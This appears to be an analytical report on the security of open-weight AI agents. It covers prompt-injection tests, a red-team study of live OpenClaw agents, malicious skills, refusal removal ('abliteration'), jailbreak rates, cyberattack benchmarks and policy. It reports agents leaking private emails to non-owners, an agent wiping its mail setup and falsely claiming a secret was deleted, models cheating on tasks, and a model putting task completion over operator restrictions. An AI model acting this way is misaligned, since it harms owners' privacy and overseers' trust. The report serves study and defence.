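CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains one of the more careful hijacking tests of an open-weight model. The agents worked in a simulated office, and CAISI hid instructions for four malicious tasks in its invented emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model, task and hiding place, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on a separate set of examples. It then used the best one in the real test, as an attacker who had practised would, but GLM-5.2 was never hijacked.

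CAISI also used an automated system that kept devising new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. This evidence is weaker because it covers only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs.

The comparison also reflects differences in filtering. CAISI tested the closed models with the filters their developers provide to the public, and the open-weight models without any added filters, as they would run on someone's own machines. That matches the setup of an operator who installs GLM-5.2 and adds nothing, but a company that hosts the model could add filters and narrow the gap. The assessment included Kimi K2.6 but not K3, which came out later.

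In a newer comparison by the AI safety company Gray Swan, open-weight models were generally, but not always, easier to manipulate than closed ones. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself. It also developed new benchmarks with Nvidia, but favouritism is unlikely to explain the ranking because Nvidia's model came last.

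Even Argon's low rate matters for an agent that reads email all day. If the 15 attacks succeeded independently, each would have about a 0.16% chance of succeeding against Argon and a 17% chance against Nemotron. If an agent running on Argon then received 100 hostile messages, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one would succeed. Real attacks aren't independent, since some situations are easier to exploit than others, but the risk still rises with the number of hostile messages.

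The tracker also qualifies the earlier evidence that open weights poorly predict whether a model follows rules. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most on tasks, and the seven models that cheated least were closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But two other closed models also cheated, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. So the developer seems to matter at least as much as whether the weights are public.

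### Two weeks with live agents

Tests with simulated mailboxes miss much of what happens when several people can talk to the same agent. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents with real email accounts, a shared Discord server and unrestricted command access. Four ran on the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and two on the closed Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner and its own isolated virtual machine, and could act without a person approving each action. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail.

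In the best-known case, a researcher gave a fictional password to Ash, a K2.5 agent that belonged to someone else, and asked it to keep the secret. She then asked Ash to delete the email containing the password, but it had no tool for doing so. After she kept pressing and twice confirmed that she wanted a reset, Ash wiped its local mail setup and lost access to its account. It claimed that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the mail provider's server. Ash's owner had to reinstall the mail software. The next day, Ash posted about the episode on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents.

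Other researchers got private information just by asking. One told Ash that time was running out and requested a table of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subjects, and later the full text of nine emails unrelated to him. Another K2.5 agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number that appeared in an email. When asked for the whole email, it sent the full text, including the number, a bank account and medical details.

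The two Claude agents also carried out most requests from people who didn't own them, such as listing and transferring files, so the failures weren't confined to the open-weight model. But the study can't show which model was safer, because the researchers didn't test both with the same attacks.

The study also doesn't show how often such failures happen. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples and say they didn't try to estimate rates. They also tested an early version of OpenClaw and gave the agents more access than a careful operator would. Bau Lab (2026), the group's account on its website, lists six cases of safe behaviour alongside ten security vulnerabilities. In some of the safe cases, agents recognised a prompt injection in a broadcast message, refused to help fake an email's sender and rejected attempts at manipulation.

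The leaks of private emails are still good evidence that people could persuade the agents to share information when the agents had to judge from a conversation who was entitled to it. A harness could instead check the sender's account before it gives the model access to the mailbox.

### Exposed installations and downloaded skills

*Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) cites press figures that 63% of the OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet lack authentication. Anyone who finds one may be able to give the agent instructions directly, without hiding them in an email. The figure excludes installations that can't be reached from the internet, so the share of all OpenClaw users at risk this way must be lower.

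An agent might do little to resist an intruder. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports more than 1,200 rounds of attacks on OpenClaw and five related frameworks, including KimiClaw. The agents often treated requests to explore the network, list folders or inspect running programs as ordinary troubleshooting. Coding agents have good reasons to do these things, but an attacker can also use them to learn how a system is laid out. The evaluation attributes the problem to both the models and the frameworks, which focused on the individual request and gave too little weight to where a series of requests was leading.

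Attackers can also reach the agent through skills. According to the same press figures, 26% of 31,000 skills, or about 8,000, had exploitable flaws. Most of those flaws may be due to carelessness, and the figure doesn't show how many skills are malicious. But someone who writes a malicious skill has an advantage over a stranger who sends an email, because the operator has chosen to install the skill and the model receives it as instructions. A skill for filing invoices could tell the agent to upload copies elsewhere. If the agent still filed the invoices correctly, the shop owner would have no reason to read the skill.

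### Claw Groups

Claw Groups, a preview from Moonshot AI, extend these problems to agents with different owners. People bring their own agents into a shared workspace, where K2.6 assigns tasks based on the agents' skills. If an agent fails or stalls, K2.6 reassigns the task or splits it. Moonshot's marketing team uses a Claw Group with separate agents that make demonstrations, benchmarks, videos and social media posts.

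Suppose the shop's agent joins a group with a supplier's agent and a web designer's agent. The three might usefully work on an online catalogue, but the shop's agent also has customers' addresses, and the supplier's agent can now send it requests. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents gave private emails to people who weren't their owners, even though each agent had only one owner. Working in a group makes it normal for an agent to take orders from someone other than its owner.

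The coordinator also depends on the other agents' reports. If the designer's agent has installed a malicious skill, its results enter the shared workspace, where other agents may read them as part of the job. One owner's careless setup can expose everyone in the group, including owners who limited what their own agents could do.

Automatic reassignment could weaken a refusal. If the shop's agent declines to share customer addresses and the coordinator counts this as a failure, the coordinator might give the task to another agent with access to the same data and fewer restrictions. Moonshot's announcement doesn't explain whether the coordinator distinguishes a refusal from a breakdown, or how owners set limits for one another's agents. Its marketing team is also an easy case, since all the agents presumably serve one company.

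Moonshot hopes that the boundaries between "my agent" and "your agent" will dissolve, but owners have good reason to keep those boundaries for files and passwords. Each harness could check its owner's permissions on every request, whoever sends it, and share only the finished result. The group would then lose some of the shared context that makes it attractive, and K2.6 would have to coordinate agents whose work it could only partly see.

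### Safeguards and what they cost

Narrow permissions are the most direct protection. The shop could let its agent read email and look up orders but not send attachments or run commands, though the agent then couldn't do any job that needs those actions. *AutoRedClaw* found this trade-off in Claude Code. Attacks succeeded less often than in OpenClaw, though still more than 20% of the time, but the agent could also do significantly less.

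An operator can limit the damage hidden instructions in emails can do by splitting the job between two agents. One agent reads the emails and fills in a form with an order number, an amount and a reason chosen from a list. The other sees only the form and can issue refunds up to a set limit. Hidden instructions can still produce a false claim, but they can't make the second agent forward invoices. Customers with unusual problems would have to wait for a person.

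Isolation keeps an agent away from the rest of the operator's computer. Shapira and colleagues put their agents on separate virtual machines, where an owner can grant access to individual services, such as read-only use of a calendar. Setup took a lot of work, because the agents often got stuck and people had to install software for them. The isolation didn't prevent the leaks, because the private emails were in accounts the agents had permission to use.

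When the agent runs on the operator's own machine, Hermes checks its commands against 47 dangerous patterns. It skips those checks when the agent runs in a container, because any damage should stay inside, and restores them if the container can reach the operator's files. Safeguards can stop an agent from working. In one setup that *AutoRedClaw* tried, a network check in OpenClaw blocked the connection to the model, so the test couldn't run.

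Vetting skills reduces the risk from strangers' code. Hermes scans a skill for known attack phrases before installing it, sorts sources into three levels of trust and can quarantine suspicious skills. Such a scan catches only attacks that its developers anticipated. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the pattern-based rules in one proposed OpenClaw defence miss encoded attacks. An operator could instead allow only skills that a trusted person has read, but would then have far fewer to choose from.

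OpenClaw can require the operator's approval before a stranger can message the agent directly. That works for a private assistant, but a shop can't approve every customer in advance, so its agent has to read messages from strangers and needs tighter limits on what it does next. When an agent deals with many people, it also helps to give it its own accounts, with only the access it needs, which keeps a hijacked agent from acting under the owner's name. In a swarm, this means more accounts to set up and check. If 300 sub-agents share the owner's login instead, the mail provider's records will show the owner as the sender of every email.

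## What changes when anyone can download the weights?

An operator who wants to contain an agent can give it separate accounts and narrow permissions. Someone who downloads a model to attack other people has no reason to do either, and the model's developer can't make them. The developer of a closed model can step in after release in several ways, most of which aren't available to a developer who publishes the weights.

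### What a developer can do after release

According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because it oversees the systems that Claude runs on. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, lists the main powers a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights: spotting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses emerge, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model.

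How much remains depends on where the published model runs.

| What the developer might want to do | On its own service | On another company's service | On a private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how people use the model | Yes | Only if the host shares its records | No |
| Filter dangerous requests and answers | Yes | Only if the host installs the filters | No |
| Block a user | Yes | Only through the host | No |
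| Correct a fault | Yes, for everyone at once | Only if the host installs the new version | Only if the owner installs it |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Only if the host agrees or the licence requires it | No |

A developer can publish a corrected version of a model, and careful operators will install it, but anyone who profits from the fault will keep the old one. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped all use of the internal model behind most of it. If that model's weights had been public, the decision would have affected only OpenAI's own machines.

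Public weights also make an agent harder to cut off. An agent built on Claude stops working when Anthropic closes the account it uses, even if the agent has taken over a dozen computers. An agent built on a downloaded model doesn't need such an account, and in principle it could install another copy of its model on any machine powerful enough to run it. This risk is theoretical, and it is remote for a model as large as K3 but less remote for one that fits on a laptop.

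This permanence also attracts honest users. AISI lists it among the benefits of open weights because nobody can change or retire a model that a company relies on.

### Why a refusal is easy to remove

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from training on an enormous amount of text and code. The developer later trains it to refuse dangerous requests, using far fewer examples, each pairing a dangerous request with a refusal. This changes how the model responds to a question about nerve agents, for example, but leaves most of its knowledge of chemistry in place.

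Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. An accounting firm might fine-tune a model on a few thousand of its own invoices so that it sorts them correctly. Anyone with the weights can use the same technique to remove a model's refusals. This takes much less data and computing than training it on a new subject, because the knowledge is already there and only the refusals have to change. AISI therefore describes refusal training as often easy to reverse.

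Most people who want a model that doesn't refuse requests can download one that someone else has already altered. Removing a model's refusals is often called "abliteration", and CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Many are probably variants of the same few models, and the number doesn't show how capable they are or what people do with them. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, treats abliterated models as a problem of terrorist misuse.

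The safeguards of open-weight models are a poor defence against anyone determined. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), written for the research group FAR.AI, reports that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% once the researchers had bypassed its safeguards. But refusals still stop people who ask out of curiosity or on impulse, and unaltered agents that drift towards something harmful by accident. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, therefore went a little too far when he told CBS News that the safeguards are "effectively meaningless".

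Closed models don't all resist misuse well either. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four closed models, and the cost varied more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and a general bypass for either would cost an estimated $14,000 or more. Attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Keeping the weights private lets a developer build strong defences, but some developers do this much better than others. Developers of closed models can also fix a weakness after someone reports it, which Moonshot can't do for copies of K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

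In a swarm, every sub-agent running on an altered copy has lost the same refusals, so an orchestrator can't count on any of them to object. Fine-tuning can also make agents more careful. An operator troubled by K3's "excessive proactiveness" could train it on cases where the right response to an obstacle is to stop and ask. Users of a closed model can do this only if the developer offers fine-tuning.

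### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning dangerous material, as Moonshot did to some extent with K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as its later training grew. It traced the rise to security content in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the public release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

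Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. In its internal test, an agent gets a program's source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has to make the program run code of the agent's choosing. The tasks use recent flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Given three attempts at each task, the version without the removal solved 90.5% and the released model 81.0%. The Indian Express reports that the released model still did better than its predecessor, K3, and that nobody outside Moonshot has verified the results.

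The difference may come down to two tasks. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reproduces Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models on the same test, 85.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 57.1% for GLM-5.3. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 18 and 12). The test may therefore have only 21 tasks, although a multiple of 21 would also fit. With 21 tasks, a gap of two could easily be chance.

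The filter probably has a small effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, so the filter could affect only what Moonshot added to K3. Exploiting a flaw also takes ordinary programming skills, such as working out why a program crashes, and a developer can't remove those skills without making the model worse at fixing code.

Even so, restoring missing knowledge should be harder than removing a model's refusals. Removing refusals only requires changing how the model responds to requests it can already carry out. Someone restoring a missing skill needs suitable examples, practice tasks that a program can score, and enough computing power for the model to learn from them. For K3.1 Pro, they would also have to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

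It is unclear how long the removal would last. Moonshot compared two versions that it had trained itself, which doesn't tell us how much extra training an outsider would need to close the gap. The removal would probably last longer if the data were filtered before the model's main training rather than only in the later stages, because the model would have less to build on. An agent with a browser can also get around the removal without any change to its weights, by looking up a published description of a flaw and working from that. The removal therefore probably restrains a coding agent less than a chatbot with no tools, though an agent can't look up skill that comes from practice as easily as it can look up facts.

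### How well open-weight models attack

In July, UK AISI / CAISI tested K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32.2%, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

These percentages include partial progress as well as full exploits. ExploitBench follows a model through a series of milestones, from making the program crash to running any code the attacker likes. K3 never reached the last milestone, so its 32.2% must come entirely from partial progress. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, or 49%.

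The institutes also placed K3 in a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

An attacker may care more about that one success than about the average. If K3 succeeds 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. With only ten runs, though, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Repeated attempts would be riskier against a real company, because a failed attack can set off an alarm. The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately built in a path for the attack. TechInformed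 stresses that nobody tested K3 against a live or defended company. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone has told it to and given it access.

The American models were tested with their filters off. That is the right way to compare ability, but the public uses those models with filters on, and K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. For an attacker without special access, the gap between K3 and the closed models may therefore be smaller than K3's score suggests.

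AISI estimates that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 is four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In simulated networks it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks. Open-weight models also cost less to run. A full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far.

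AISI made this estimate before K3's weights came out. It warns that open-weight models may not repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, which would widen the gap again. Moonshot's scores for K3.1 Pro point the other way on one public test and not on another. (A dash means no published score.)

| Model | Type | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's internal test |
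|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, October version | Open-weight | – | – | 85.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 83.0 | 30.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 91.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 100 | 42.4 | – |

On ExploitBench, K3.1 Pro came within two points of the average that the leading American models had reached three months earlier. That fits Moonshot's claim, reported by Maier, that the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The score of Moonshot's best model also appears to have more than doubled between July and October, despite the data removal, though part of the rise may be because Moonshot ran the test differently from the two institutes. On ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked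 Hugging Face, K3.1 Pro scored less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra.

None of these tests shows whether anyone has used an open-weight agent in a real attack. The best-documented cases of agents attacking real targets, the one at Hugging Face and those in AISI's July runs, all involved closed models. This is weak evidence that open-weight agents do less harm. Investigators could reconstruct those cases because OpenAI and AISI had kept the agents' records. A criminal who runs GLM-5.2 on rented machines won't hand over records, and the victim may see the intrusion without learning which model was used.

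### The case for open weights

Hugging Face's experience in July is one of the best arguments for open weights. Its staff needed help analyzing attackers' code to investigate an attack. CBS News reports that the guardrails on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified this work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

Attackers and defenders often need the same help, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers will sometimes stop defenders too. The developer of a closed model could reduce the problem by giving trusted security teams a version with fewer filters. But a company in the middle of an attack can't wait for approval, and a small company may never have thought to apply.

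More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a similar case in a July letter. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that open models let more people find and fix weaknesses.

This argument depends on whether defenders gain more than attackers from the same model. Defenders have the source code and can search it before anyone attacks, and one repair can protect every user. Moonshot argues that open models could help with older software that rarely gets a security review, but such software is often the slowest to receive repairs. If nobody maintains a program, a flaw may go unrepaired even after a defender finds it, so an attacker who finds it can use it for years.

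AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before the same ability becomes available without safeguards. If the gap is shrinking, defenders have less time.

Moonshot's release policy relies on a similar idea. The Indian Express quotes the company as aiming not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a real limit, and few developers have stated one so plainly. But it rises with every new closed model, so it never permanently rules out a given level of ability. It also doesn't account for what people can actually do with the models. When an open-weight model catches up with a closed model whose filters block attacks, many people gain an ability they didn't have before, even though the frontier hasn't moved.

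Open weights let outsiders inspect a model, which is useful whether attackers or defenders gain more from the release. AISI does some safety research that requires access to a model's weights. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, the head of Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, says that outsiders can rarely examine the inner workings of closed models. His company assessed DeepSeek's 4.1 model and found large safety improvements, but also cases in which the model prioritized finishing its task over the operator's restrictions. That resembles K3's proactiveness, and operators who read about it can set tighter limits. Fangcun works in AI safety assessment, so it has an interest in more inspection, but a developer would not be eager to publicize such a finding itself.

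Anthropic didn't sign the letter. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and thought it "at least as likely" that they do the opposite. Both views have some support. Researchers do learn from having the weights, as AISI's work shows, but the resulting safeguards are hard to keep in place when anyone can train them away. Both sides also have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models, while NVIDIA sells the chips that open-weight models run on and hosts K3.

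The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the benefits and risks don't all grow at the same rate as models become more capable. An accounting firm gains a lot from a downloadable model that can sort invoices, and nobody else is much worse off. A model that can break into a well-defended network would help the firm little more, but it would be much more useful to criminals. Someone can therefore consistently support publishing most models and oppose publishing a few.

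### Who can still act

Most people will use K3.1 Pro through a host because the model is too large to run on their own hardware. It is as large as K3, for which Moonshot AI recommended 64 or more accelerators, and IT之家 puts its files at about 1.4 terabytes even with each weight compressed to four bits. Hosts can keep records, add filters and close accounts, which gives them some of the control that the developer has lost.

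Hosts may not want to do any of this. Customers often choose an open-weight model for privacy, and a host that keeps records could lose them to one that doesn't. Customers can also rent the accelerators and install the model themselves. The owner of the machines may then see how busy the machines are but not what the agents are doing, though the owner still knows who pays and can shut the machines down.

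Hosts also operate under different governments. TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems. A host could therefore run the model without American chips, and rules for American chip makers and cloud companies wouldn't reach every host.

Smaller models avoid these limits. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights, about a fifth as many as K3.1 Pro, yet it scored slightly higher on Moonshot's internal hacking test. At four bits per weight, its files would take up about 276 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single large server. Most hobbyists couldn't afford such a server, but a small company or a criminal group easily could. If developers keep getting the same ability from fewer weights, users will depend less on hosts each year.

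A licence can influence large hosts. K3.1 Pro's licence requires them to sign separate agreements with Moonshot. The company could use these to demand filters or reports of misuse, although the terms that Metro Libre lists concern only money and the display of the model's name. The newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* called K3's licence restrictive when Moonshot released that model in July. Such restrictions work on businesses that Moonshot could sue, but they are unlikely to deter someone planning a break-in, who is already prepared to violate more serious rules.

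The European Union's AI Act imposes duties directly on developers. It exempts free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless they pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

K3.1 Pro could plausibly fall under these rules. Training takes about six calculations per active weight for each token, and the model uses about 104 billion of its weights at a time. It would therefore pass the threshold after

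10²⁵ / (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 16 trillion tokens,

which is within the usual range for a large model. But some of the duties fit open weights badly. A developer can test a model before publishing it as thoroughly as a closed developer can. It can report incidents only if it hears about them, and it hears little from private machines. Protecting the weights from theft also makes little sense when anyone may download them.

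China, where Moonshot and DeepSeek are based, may restrict some releases. In October it proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. The draft was open for public comment, and The Indian Express reports that it cites risks to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. It isn't clear whether a general coding model that also finds flaws would count as such a tool, or whether putting weights on a foreign website would count as exporting them. If both did, K3.1 Pro's successor might need permission before release. The rules could do little to restrict K3.1 Pro itself, because people outside China have been able to download it since 4 November.
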